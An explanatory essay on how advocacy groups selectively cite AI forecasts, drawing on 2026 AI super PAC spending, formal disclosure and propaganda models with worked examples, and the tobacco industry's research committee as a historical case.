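# How advocacy groups use AI forecasts selectively

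## What selective use of a forecast is

Selective use of a forecast means citing a real forecast because it supports an aim one already has, while leaving out comparable forecasts that do not. It happens in fields such as energy planning and climate policy, where governments have to make decisions before the facts are known. It is now common in arguments over artificial intelligence (AI), where most policy proposals depend on a claim about what the technology will do and when.

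Suppose a research institute publishes a report that collects twelve published estimates of the share of a country's jobs that AI will eliminate by 2035. The lowest is 3 per cent, the highest is 30, and most fall between 6 and 12. A group that wants a tax on automation sends out a press release that cites only the 30 per cent estimate and links to the report. A business lobby that opposes the tax sends out a release that cites only the 3 per cent estimate. Both numbers are in the report, and both groups cite it correctly, but a legislator who reads only one of the releases will get an impression of the evidence that nobody at the institute shares.

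A forecast here is a statement about the future that includes a date, a quantity or a probability, so "AI will change everything" does not count. A scenario is a possible future worked out in detail and offered without a claim that it is the most likely one, so a group that quotes a scenario as a prediction changes its meaning. An advocacy group is any organised party that seeks a policy outcome, including companies, unions and officials' staffs as well as campaigners.

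Being quoted by an interested party does not make a forecast false, and the 30 per cent estimate could be the best of the twelve. But the legislator learns less from hearing it quoted than from finding it in the full report. The practical problem is how far to discount it, that is, how much to lower its weight because of how someone chose it.

### Three marks

A case of selective use has three marks, and it needs all of them:

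1. Prior aim. The group held its policy aim before it took up the forecast.
2. Omission. The group left out comparable forecasts that it knew of or could easily have found.
3. One-way citation. The group would not have cited the forecast had it come out the other way.

The prior-aim mark separates advocates, who already had an aim, from people whom a forecast persuaded, and it does not imply that having an aim is wrong. It is usually the easiest mark to check because groups' founding statements and testimony are dated.

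Omission is harder to judge because it depends on which forecasts are comparable. Two forecasts are comparable when they cover the same quantity over roughly the same period, use roughly the same definition, and are of similar quality. A union that quotes a government agency's projection need not also cite a blogger's guess. But quality is a matter of judgement, and a group can always find a flaw in an estimate it dislikes. One workable check is whether the group applies the same standard to estimates it likes. If the tax campaigners reject the 3 per cent estimate because it rests on a small survey, but keep a 30 per cent estimate that rests on a smaller one, their objection to small surveys is a pretext.

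One-way citation can't be observed directly, because it involves forecasts that a group did not cite, but it does leave traces over time. For example, a group may quote a forecaster's yearly survey while the numbers rise and stop quoting it the year they fall. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC (a US political committee that may raise unlimited sums for its own independent campaigning), left a similar trace with election results rather than forecasts. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) recounts that Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024, saying "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning, and Fairshake said much less when he won.

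For anyone weighing evidence, the most important question is whether the group would have reported the forecast whatever it showed. If the tax campaigners would have passed on the institute's findings regardless, reading the press release is nearly as good as reading the report. If they would have spoken up only for a high number, the reader learns only that at least one of an unknown number of forecasts was high.

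### What it is not

Fabrication is the easiest practice to distinguish from selective use. A fabricator invents or alters a forecast, and a fact-checker can catch it. In selective use the forecast is real, and a fact-checker who follows the group's link will find the 30 per cent figure there. That is a large part of the appeal of selective use.

Biased production happens before selective use. An interested party commissions many studies or forecasts and publishes only the ones it likes, so readers can't find the rest. With selective use, the omitted forecasts are public, and a diligent reader can find them in an afternoon. The two often occur together, as they did in the tobacco industry's methods.

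Sales hype is less specific than either. A company that promises to transform its customers' businesses has usually given no date or number that anyone could hold it to, and customers expect some exaggeration. The distinction is less clear when the company's lobbyists use a sales forecast in a submission to a legislature.

Then there is open advocacy. The tax campaigners could have written that estimates run from 3 to 30 per cent, that most fall between 6 and 12, and that they trust the highest because it counts clerical work that the others miss. They would be arguing just as hard for the same tax, and nobody could fairly accuse them of selective use. (The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. draws a related line in sorting the roles of advisers, between those who narrow a decision-maker's choices and those who lay them out.)

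### Hard cases

The marks of selective use fit some positions in the AI debate badly. Suppose some people read a forecast that puts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks) five years away, become alarmed, and start a safety group to campaign for a slowdown. The forecast came before their aim, so their use of it at the founding is not selective, however one-sided it looks.

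That exemption is temporary. Two years later the group has staff, donors and a public position, and it already has an aim when each new forecast comes out. The test from then on is how it responds when the founding forecast changes. If the forecaster pushes the date back by six years and the group keeps quoting the old one, it is using the forecast selectively. Updating promptly when the date moves closer proves very little, because that revision suits the group's aim.

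Among people who read the full range of AI timelines, those who start urgent campaigns are mostly the ones convinced by the short timelines. People who think the danger is remote are more likely to end up in groups that oppose regulation. Each group can honestly report what its members believe, but a legislator who hears only from groups will still hear mostly from the two ends of the range.

When an AI company forecasts its own product, the forecaster is also an interested party. If the company publishes only one forecast, it has not chosen among comparable public ones, and the concern is hype or, if it withholds gloomier internal forecasts, biased production. Selective use begins when its lobbyists cite that forecast to support a bill and leave out what outsiders expect. Companies also speak to several audiences, which makes one-way citation easier to spot, since a company may give investors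 its fastest timeline and regulators its slowest. The company's forecast can still be useful, because its engineers may know more than any outsider about the next model and the company can partly make the forecast come true. Readers have to weigh these advantages against the company's incentives.

An official can also use forecasts selectively by citing one that failed. Suppose a minister tells parliament that experts predicted mass unemployment from AI by 2025, that it never came, and that new labour protections are therefore unnecessary. The minister has picked one miss out of a record of hits and misses. The three marks apply unchanged here, except that the comparable items are the other forecasts whose dates have passed, including any that proved too cautious. The marks also apply to a critic of AI hype who collects only the predictions that failed, and they overlap with what the researcher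 Seth Baum describes as politicised skepticism, doubt that people promote for political ends. Readers can also check whether the date has passed and whether the forecaster predicted what the minister claims.

### Why forecasts are easier to select from than measurements

Groups also select from measurements. After the November 2026 elections, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, "a roughly 92% success rate". White split the record by how close each race had been. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite. In competitive races it won 10 out of 18, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost. According to White, crypto committees deliberately spread small sums over near-certain winners, partly to reward loyalty and partly to raise the win rate.

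The 92 per cent figure was true but left out the most revealing part. White needed only ten days after the vote and public records to show this, but a forecast about 2035 is harder to check that way.

Advocates who need an extreme figure can usually find a real one, partly because there are so many forecasts. Any bank, think tank or professor can publish an estimate of AI's effect on jobs. If each of twelve forecasters, working independently, has a one in ten chance of producing an extreme figure because of noisy data or odd assumptions, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. With thirty forecasters, it is about 96 per cent.

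Differing definitions give groups more forecasts to choose from. A count of jobs "exposed" to AI will be far larger than a count of jobs lost. Forecast dates for AGI also vary with the definition, so a group can move the date by years by choosing whose definition to use, without misquoting anyone. People also dispute definitions of measured things, but in those cases they can at least go back to the records and recount.

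The outcome of a forecast is often known only long after the vote that the forecast was meant to sway. Some forecasts can never be clearly tested. If a campaigner quotes a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2040 and none occurs, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because it also implied an 80 per cent chance of no catastrophe.

### The groups in the AI debate, and what they spent in 2026

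The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 put many of the interested parties on the record, because super PACs must report their fundraising and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Two networks dominated, both with backing from the AI industry. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026). Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, which appeared some months later, wants stronger safeguards and draws much of its support from Anthropic. Each network runs one committee for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans.

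Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, put Leading the Future's fundraising at more than $140 million in October and reported that Brockman had recently withdrawn a $25 million donation after pressure from tech workers. Public First's finances are harder to follow because US law does not require the nonprofit at its centre, Public First Action, to name its donors. Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million on the condition, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that the money not be spent on elections. The nonprofit also funds the network's three super PACs, so if the condition is being met, that funding comes from other gifts.

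Smaller committees were also active. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reviews the results race by race, and *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) covers a late entrant on the Democratic side.

| Group | Position | Reported spending | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers and activists who want stronger AI rules | $1.2 million planned against three candidates whom Leading the Future backed; $612,000 against a Republican in North Carolina | Curi; White |
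| Tomorrow Together | Democratic, for regulation | $2.5 million in ads against two Republican senators | Gold |
| You Can Push Back | For AI regulation; the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen pays for it | $977,000 for a Democrat in a Colorado primary | White |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Conservative; promotes AI | Just over $1 million in Michigan, $810,000 in Maine and $171,000 in Iowa, all for Senate candidates who lost | White |

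The Next Web, citing White's spending tracker, puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. (The $250 million in White's headline includes crypto industry money.) Most of that went to the primaries, where the two big networks spent $50.7 million, according to Sledge's analysis of the filings, published in The Intercept five days before the election. They spent $21.3 million of it in the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. The Next Web reports higher figures for that race, more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him, possibly because the two outlets counted different filings. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

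After that the networks pulled back. When Sledge wrote, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The people Sledge interviewed attributed this to public anger over data centres and jobs. Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive race in November, $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, failed.

This money seems mostly not to have paid for selective use of AI forecasts, because the networks' ads often did not mention AI. Koltai (2026) found this in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an analysis of more than 300 online video ad campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. One Leading the Future committee praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while its sister committee promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees likewise ran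 ads friendly or hostile to President Trump depending on the voters they wanted. None of the four ads Koltai compared mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) had already reported in April that most of these committees' ads left out AI, and linked this to polls in which most voters were sceptical of AI.

Some ads did take up the subject, especially those from Democratic campaigns. Curi (2026), in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*, described a $4 million purchase to test how much worry about AI would move voters. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) lists 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats ran ads on "tech accountability", which by some estimates cost about $60 million. Tech Oversight is itself an advocacy group and defined the category broadly enough to include ads about an opponent's billionaire donors. The ads usually covered the cost of living, data centres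 and political favours to big companies, which they could discuss without a dated prediction. Some also warned of AI's dangers, and a few of those may have relied on a forecast.

The networks' leaders were no more specific in interviews. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future told CNBC in July that the technology was still in its "early innings" but spreading quickly, and Brad Carson of Public First spoke of many benefits and many dangers. Neither remark included a date or a number, so neither was a forecast.

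The numbers these groups gave policymakers were sometimes counts of supporters. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, advertised more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* traced most of the list to online ads that had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by early March. The group had not mentioned this. Forecasts are used for the same kind of persuasion, which is aimed more at officials, their staff and journalists than at voters. It mostly takes place in testimony, position papers and press releases, which election filings don't record.

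## Formal models of how true forecasts can mislead

Philosophers of science and economists have built models in which everyone passes on only true information, yet the person who receives it can still end up confidently wrong. This could happen to an official who reads a real forecast in a press release and gives it a little weight, which seems reasonable. Most of the models concern experiments or product data, so they need some adaptation before they apply to forecasts.

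### Scientists, policymakers and a propagandist

The philosophers Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated the tobacco industry's methods to see whether they could have worked in principle. Their model has two options, A and B, such as an old and a new treatment. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B succeeds slightly more often, but the scientists know only that it is either a little better than A or worse by the same amount.

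Each scientist starts with a random credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how probable they think it is that B is better. In each round, scientists with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times. The others use A, which teaches them nothing. All of them then update by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. (Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.) The run ends when every scientist is more than 99 per cent sure that B is better, or when none of them tries B any more.

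Policymakers in the model run no experiments. They start out sceptical of B, with credences below 0.5, and each of them hears directly from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and wants the policymakers to prefer A. Each round, the propagandist sends all of them only the studies in which B failed more often than it succeeded. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing, which means passing on only the favourable ones among independent researchers' results. Nobody falsifies anything, and the scientists publish all their work.

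In many simulations, the scientists correctly concluded that B was better while the policymakers became nearly certain that A was. Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'. These results are averages over 1,000 runs for each setting, excluding runs in which the scientists settled on A (at most about one in ten).

### One round worked by hand

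This example is not in the paper but uses its assumptions. Suppose 20 scientists each try B ten times, and B's true success rate is 0.55. A study has a 26.2 per cent chance of showing four or fewer successes, which favours A. The chance of exactly five successes is 23.4 per cent, and of six or more, 50.4 per cent. In an average round, about five of the 20 studies favour A, the worse option, although every scientist did honest work.

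Each success is 11/9 times as probable if B is better than if it is worse (0.55 against 0.45), and each failure is 9/11 times as probable. A study with x successes in ten trials therefore multiplies the odds that B is better by (11/9)^(2x − 10), which adds (2x − 10) × 0.2007 to the log-odds. Six successes add 0.40, four subtract 0.40, and five leave the policymaker's belief unchanged.

An average study has 5.5 successes and adds 0.20. The propagandist forwards only real studies, but these average about 3.5 successes, and each subtracts about 0.61. An average round has 5.2 of them, which together subtract 3.18. A policymaker who hears k scientists directly gains 0.20k and loses 3.18. She breaks even at k = 15.8, so she has to hear at least 16 of the 20 scientists to come out ahead.

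Suppose she starts with a credence of 25 per cent and hears ten scientists. An average round lowers her credence to about 9 per cent, and a second lowers it to about 3 per cent. Without the propagandist, the same ten scientists would have raised it to about 71 per cent in one round.

Part of the damage comes from double counting. When a scientist the policymaker listens to gets a result that favours A, it reaches her twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. If she recognised the duplicates, she would need to hear only nine scientists. Weatherall and colleagues reran their simulations without double counting and found a similar pattern, but the propagandist had less influence, especially on policymakers who heard many scientists.

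### What shifts the balance

The same calculation gives quite different results for other kinds of research. Each row below is for 20 scientists and counts duplicates twice, as in the main version of the model.

| B's true success rate | Trials per study | Studies that favour A | Scientists a policymaker must hear to stay ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 5 | 41% | More than all 20 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 26% | 16 |
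| 0.55 | 100 | 13% | 2 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 5% | 1 |

These figures fit what Weatherall and colleagues found by simulation. When B is much better than A, few studies favor A, so the propagandist has little to send. Larger studies mislead less often but carry more weight when they do. Once studies are large enough, misleading ones are so rare that the propagandist can do almost nothing. For the same reason, if a field can run 100 trials a round, two studies of 50 trials protect policymakers better than ten studies of 10.

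Policymakers always benefited from hearing more scientists, but often didn't benefit from having more scientists in the field. Suppose the policymaker in the worked example has time to hear ten scientists. In an average round, her beliefs move toward the truth if the field has 12 scientists, but away from it if the field has 13. The extra scientist gives the propagandist more misleading studies to share, and she never hears the rest of that scientist's work. A legislator with a fixed amount of reading time is in a similar position as more institutes publish AI forecasts.

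The effect of slow agreement among scientists depends on whether policymakers are moving toward the truth or away from it during the debate. Weatherall and colleagues compared a ring, where each scientist hears from only two colleagues and agreement comes slowly, with a network where everyone hears from everyone. When B succeeded 70 per cent of the time and studies had 20 trials, policymakers' beliefs became more accurate each round, and the slower ring left them better informed. At 55 per cent and five trials, their beliefs became less accurate each round, and a longer debate gave the propagandist more rounds to mislead them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had found that slow communication can help scientists by keeping them from settling too early on a wrong theory, but the delay may harm the public.

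### Biased production and the fair journalist

In the second version of the model, the propagandist uses biased production, which means running honest studies of B and publishing only the ones that favour A. Adding independent scientists always helps in this version, because the propagandist no longer draws on their results.

The propagandist does best by splitting the work into the smallest possible studies. With a budget of 50 trials, a single study of 50 would lower a policymaker's log-odds by only about 0.2 on average, because it would usually favour B and go unpublished. Five studies of ten trials would lower them by 0.8. Fifty studies of one trial would yield about 22 published failures and lower the log-odds by 4.5, more than twice what ten honest scientists with ten trials each would add.

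Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is often the better strategy, particularly when the field is large and the question is hard. Forecasting seems to meet both conditions. Selective sharing also costs little, and critics have no industry funding to point to.

A funder can also bias research without hiding anything. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner use the term industrial selection for when a company finds scientists whose methods already tend to give the answer it likes and pays them to do more. Their example is a class of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. According to Zocalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion*, drug companies mostly funded researchers who measured heartbeats rather than deaths, and the drugs increased deaths. A donor could do the same in forecasting by paying for more work from groups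 whose methods give early AGI dates. Published forecasts would then lean early, and even a legislator who read all of them would be misled.

Accurate research on a related subject can also mislead. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses cases in which companies fund sound, often high-quality research that changes how people understand the causes of a problem. Tobacco companies, for instance, paid for good research on asbestos and lung cancer. A lobby would be doing something similar if it answered every question about AI and jobs with careful forecasts of the effects of an ageing workforce.

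The last version of the model has no propagandist, and policymakers get all their evidence from a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one randomly chosen study for each side in every round. Weatherall and colleagues compared this journalist with one who reports two studies at random and one who reports everything. Policymakers' beliefs were never more accurate under fair reporting and were often much less accurate, although they still moved towards the truth. In the worked example, a fair pair of studies adds about 0.11 to the log-odds in an average round, against 0.40 for two studies picked at random, so policymakers learn at roughly a quarter of the speed.

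### From studies to forecast dates

The policymakers in this model apply Bayes' rule correctly to each study but never account for how the propagandist selected it. Someone who knew the selection rule could do much better. About five of 20 studies will favour A if B is better, compared with about ten if B is worse. Receiving exactly five studies that favour A would therefore be good evidence for B, since that count alone is about 15 times as probable if B is better than if it is worse.

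But this only works because she knows there were 20 scientists. With only ten, the same bundle of five would be about 3.6 times as probable if B were worse, so she should draw the opposite conclusion.

If a campaign group quotes only the earliest of several AGI forecasts, its date gets more alarming on average as the number of forecasters grows, even if nobody's opinion about AI has changed. In an invented example, 20 forecasters each publish a date for AGI, and the dates follow a bell curve centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of five years, so about two thirds of them fall between 2035 and 2045. The earliest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the centre, which puts it near 2031. With five forecasters it would fall near 2034, and with 50 near 2029.

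A legislator who sees only the quoted date has to estimate the centre of the forecasts from it. If she knows that the group picked the earliest forecast, how many forecasts there were and how widely they were spread, she can work out how many years to add. The table gives the centre she should infer from a quoted date of 2031.

| Standard deviation of the forecasts | 5 forecasts | 20 forecasts | 50 forecasts |
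| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 2034 | 2037 | 2038 |
| 5 years | 2037 | 2040 | 2042 |
| 10 years | 2043 | 2050 | 2053 |

The same true quotation is compatible with a centre anywhere from 2034 to 2053. The spread of the forecasts matters more here than their number, and a press release that quotes one date gives neither. Even a reader who knew both would estimate the centre with a standard error of about 2.6 years, compared with 1.1 years if she could average all 20 dates.

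### Why silence should give a group away

Economists have asked whether an audience's suspicion alone would force a group to show everything. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can withhold any of them but can't misreport them, and the buyer buys more the better she thinks the product is. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing course and the buyer accounts for the salesman's motives, he discloses everything that matters to her. She assumes that whatever he withholds is as bad as it could be, so he always does at least as well by showing it.

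Economists call this result unraveling, and Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument. Smith shows the steps with student grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with 3.8 or more show theirs to employers. Employers will assume a silent student has the average of everyone below 3.8, which is 2.9. Every silent student above 2.9 then does better by showing their grades. Once they do, employers assume the remaining silent students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 show theirs too. This continues until nobody gains from staying silent.

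If forecasts worked like this, selective use would fail. A legislator who read a single early date would assume that all the omitted forecasts were very late, and the group would have to show her the whole list to correct that impression. But Milgrom points out that his result rests on the extreme assumption that the buyer can check a statement like "I have reported everything I know."

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few of the items. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, and she correctly infers that the rest are no better than the weakest one she has seen. She isn't fooled, though she learns less than she would from the full set. A legislator who reads one-page press releases is in a similar position. The buyer's inference depends on knowing how many items there are. Milgrom mentions the case where she doesn't know and leaves it for later work.

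### Why silence often gives nothing away

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why company managers often keep quiet about things like their own earnings forecasts. The explanation economists now associate with him is that the audience can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for managers with no news.

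Suppose that one in five of Smith's students has no grade record yet and cannot prove it. Applying the general formula in Smith's lecture gives an equilibrium cut-off of 2.62. Students with lower grades withhold them, and employers treat silence as a grade of 2.62, so they overestimate every student who withholds a grade. About 31 per cent of the students who have records withhold them. If only one student in 20 lacked a record, about 18 per cent of the others would still do so.

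When a campaign leaves out a forecast, its staff may have read and disliked it, or never come across it, so omission alone doesn't prove selective use. Because some omissions are innocent, a sensible legislator can't assume the worst about all of them, which protects campaigns that omit forecasts deliberately.

*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) models a sender who holds a large body of data and can withhold any part of it. The sender's best strategy is to withhold just enough unfavourable data that the rest looks like an honest sample from a more favourable world. Suppose an advocacy group wants people to believe that AGI is close, and that 60 per cent of forecasts would be early if it were close, but only 40 per cent if it were far off. AGI is in fact far off, and the group has 60 early forecasts and 90 late ones. If it drops 50 of the late ones, 60 per cent of the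 remaining 100 are early, the same share an honest group would publish if AGI were close. An appendix that includes many unwelcome forecasts is therefore weaker evidence of good faith than it looks.

Gao shows that when the audience knows how much data a sender has, the sender can no longer pass off a selection as the full data, and so discloses everything. When the audience doesn't know, the deception hurts senders who have little data or a strong case. They disclose everything they have, but the audience is still suspicious of them because other senders hide data.

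Track records can mislead in the same way. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, a 2019 paper, considers a trader who can hide the early part of a trading record from an audience that doesn't know when the record began. A trader with a poor start can pass as someone who started later. A forecaster could do the same by publishing a record that begins just after a run of bad predictions.

Unraveling also needs an audience that responds to every improvement in the evidence, which a legislator who votes yes or no does not. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) analyses disclosure to people who choose among a few options, where senders may be able to withhold some information. For example, suppose a legislator will back a safety bill if she expects AGI by 2040. She knows that a group has commissioned a forecast, and she thinks that 2030, 2038 and 2046 are equally likely results.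 The average is 2038, so she backs the bill if the group says nothing. A group that holds the 2030 forecast therefore gains nothing by showing it, and if it stays silent, she can't distinguish it from a group that holds the 2046 forecast.

Costs can also prevent disclosure, including the cost of proving that information is recent. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models a sender who privately knows the age of an accurate observation of something that keeps changing. If certifying the age costs anything, senders with recent observations may pay to prove it, while those with sufficiently old ones stay quiet. Readers might reasonably suspect that an undated AI forecast is old.

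### When rival groups correct each other

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that an opposing group can be relied on to supply what the first group left out only under certain conditions. A decision-maker who understands the parties' motives and knows which facts are relevant may not need competition between them, because she can be suspicious of what they leave out. If she lacks that understanding or knowledge, competition is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce how much she needs to know beforehand, because whatever the truth is, one of them gains from her knowing it.

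Competition can also make things worse. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example with two drug companies, whose drugs each have a 20 per cent chance of working for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company decides whether to reveal how well its own drug works.

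If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25 per cent of patients. If only one does, its share falls to 20 per cent and its rival's rises to 40, because most patients learn that the first drug won't help them. If both reveal, each sells to 34 per cent. Both companies would do better if both revealed, but each does better by staying quiet whatever the other does, so neither reveals anything and patients learn nothing.

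The outcome changes if each company can also publish results about its rival's drug. Each then wants to expose the other, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica show more generally that competition can't reduce what the audience learns, whatever the parties want, as long as any one of them could alone provide as much information as all of them together.

The condition roughly holds for published forecasts, because a business lobby can cite anything that a union leaves out. It fails for forecasts that AI companies keep to themselves, because no rival can cite them. The result also assumes that the audience takes in everything without effort, so nobody can keep it from noticing one forecast by sending many others. That assumption is implausible for a busy legislative office.

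Rival groups at least give a legislator both ends of the range. In the example with 20 forecast dates, a group on the other side would quote the latest, which on average falls near 2049. The midpoint between 2031 and 2049 is 2040, the correct centre, and she can find it without knowing how many forecasts there are or how widely they vary. This works only if the forecasts are spread symmetrically. In the earlier example about jobs, the two press releases quoted 3 and 30 per cent. The midpoint of those figures is 16.5 per cent, well above the 6 to 12 per cent range where most of the estimates fell.

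Journalists who quote both sides can pass this distortion on to voters. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro 2014) models a journalist who reports one randomly chosen expert's opinion and then asks the opposing interest group for a comment. The experts are either evenly divided or unanimous and correct. Each group can pay an expert to represent it, which costs more when all the experts disagree with the group, because the hired expert then loses professional standing.

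On many topics, balanced reporting works well. Groups pay for an expert only when opinion is divided, so a report with two sides tells the voter that the question is open. But when the stakes are high and a consensus is likely, both groups find it worthwhile to have an expert whatever the state of opinion. Every report then has two sides, and the voter learns nothing from it. In Shapiro's model, even an opinionated journalist then informs voters better than a balanced one, because she will report one-sided expert opinion as one-sided when it suits her.

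In the simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, the fair journalist's audience still learned, though slowly. The journalist drew on real studies, and those for B were a little stronger on average. Shapiro's interest groups, by contrast, can always produce an expert, so the existence of a second opinion gives the audience no information.

An audience may do better hearing from groups that share the same extreme preference than from opposed groups. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite work by Sourav Bhattacharya and Arijit Mukherjee showing that this can happen when the audience doesn't know whether each group is informed, which is Dye's problem with several senders. A plausible reason is that two allied groups are unlikely both to have missed an important forecast, so their silence is more suspicious when neither mentions one.

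### Where forecasts break the models

In the simulation by Weatherall and colleagues, each study is a fresh sample of B's actual success rate, so errors in different studies tend to cancel. Forecasters reason from past trends instead of sampling the future, and they often use the same data and read each other's work, so their errors are less likely to cancel.

When forecasters share models, both the selected forecast and the average of the full list become less reliable. Suppose the 20 AGI dates come from four independent models of progress, each adopted by five forecasters. The earliest date is then the earliest of four, and on average it falls near 2035 instead of 2031. A legislator who corrects for selection but assumes the 20 forecasts are independent adds nine years and arrives at 2044, four years too late. Even if she reads the entire list, the standard error of its average is 2.5 years,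 not the 1.1 years she would calculate by assuming independence.

An error common to all the forecasters is worse, because averaging doesn't reduce it. If all 20 assume that spending on computing power will keep growing at its recent rate, and it doesn't, the centre of the list will be wrong by however much that assumption matters. The legislator can learn what forecasters think by recovering the centre from a selected quotation, but the models of selective sharing don't help her judge whether the forecasters are right.

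The models also rely on a steady stream of outcomes. In the simulation, scientists become 99 per cent sure of B because they keep trying it and it keeps working slightly more often than A. A policymaker who hears from enough of them becomes more confident in B too. Next year's AGI forecasts will reflect some new evidence about AI, but they can't reflect whether AGI arrived on a forecast date such as 2040, because that date will still be in the future. Without such observations, a disagreement among forecasters can last as long as the policy debate, and in the simulation a long disagreement helps the propagandist whenever policymakers are losing confidence in B.

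Bayes' rule is also hard to apply to AGI forecasts. The policymaker in the worked example knows exactly how probable four successes in ten are if B is better and if it is worse. A legislator would similarly need to know how likely a forecaster would be to name 2031 if AGI will actually arrive in 2045, and there are no past AGI arrivals from which to estimate that. The legislator might get a rough idea from the same forecaster's shorter-range predictions whose dates have passed, provided the forecaster has published all of them.

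## Archives and public records on tobacco and climate change

The modeller decides what each party in a formal model knows, but outsiders to a real dispute usually have to guess. When a campaign leaves out an unwelcome forecast, for example, outsiders can't tell whether its staff ever read it.

Internal papers can show what an organization knew and intended. If a company's scientists sent its managers a forecast in 1982, and its chief executive later told the public that nobody could make such forecasts, the company can't claim ignorance. A dated planning memo can also show that a group chose its aim before it considered the evidence.

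But archives are selective too, because outsiders mostly get to read a group's files only when a court orders their release, an employee leaks them or the group publishes them. Many people have sued cigarette and oil companies, so far more of their files are public than those of campaign groups and unions. Few embarrassing memos from environmental groups have surfaced, partly because those groups have been sued less.

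### The tobacco companies' committee

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the most widely read publication in the world, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year doctors at the Sloan-Kettering hospital reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, the heads of all but one of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 15 December 1953 to decide how to respond, though Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* gives the date as 14 December. With the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC).

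Congressman Henry Waxman later released two of the firm's memos from that month. The executives had asked for a campaign "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature", and the firm described the link to cancer as "a serious problem of public relations". According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill, the firm's head, had persuaded the executives that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it.

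The committee introduced itself on 4 January 1954 with a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which PBS says ran in 448 newspapers. Later that year it sent a pamphlet, "A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy", to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The pamphlet emphasised research that suited the industry and questioned the rest, which Weatherall and colleagues treat as a clear case of selective sharing. The committee also practised biased production, paying for new research and promoting the results that helped the industry. According to Tobacco Tactics, the law firm Covington & Burling observed privately in 1963 that most of this research was "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory".

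In *Public Relations, Science, and Tobacco Harm*, Forster, Bowden and colleagues assessed how the committee reviewed the published epidemiology between 1954 and 1964, and found the operation "reasonably comprehensive, responsive, and unbiased". This reflects well on how the staff read the literature, but it also means the committee could not plead ignorance of the research it played down. That applies less to the 1954 pamphlet, which came at the start of the period, than to what the committee told the public later. The companies' own research also linked smoking to disease.

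These papers came out too late to inform decisions in the 1950s. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first studies based on internal tobacco documents to 1995. A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the committee's successor, and in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, barred the companies from recreating it.

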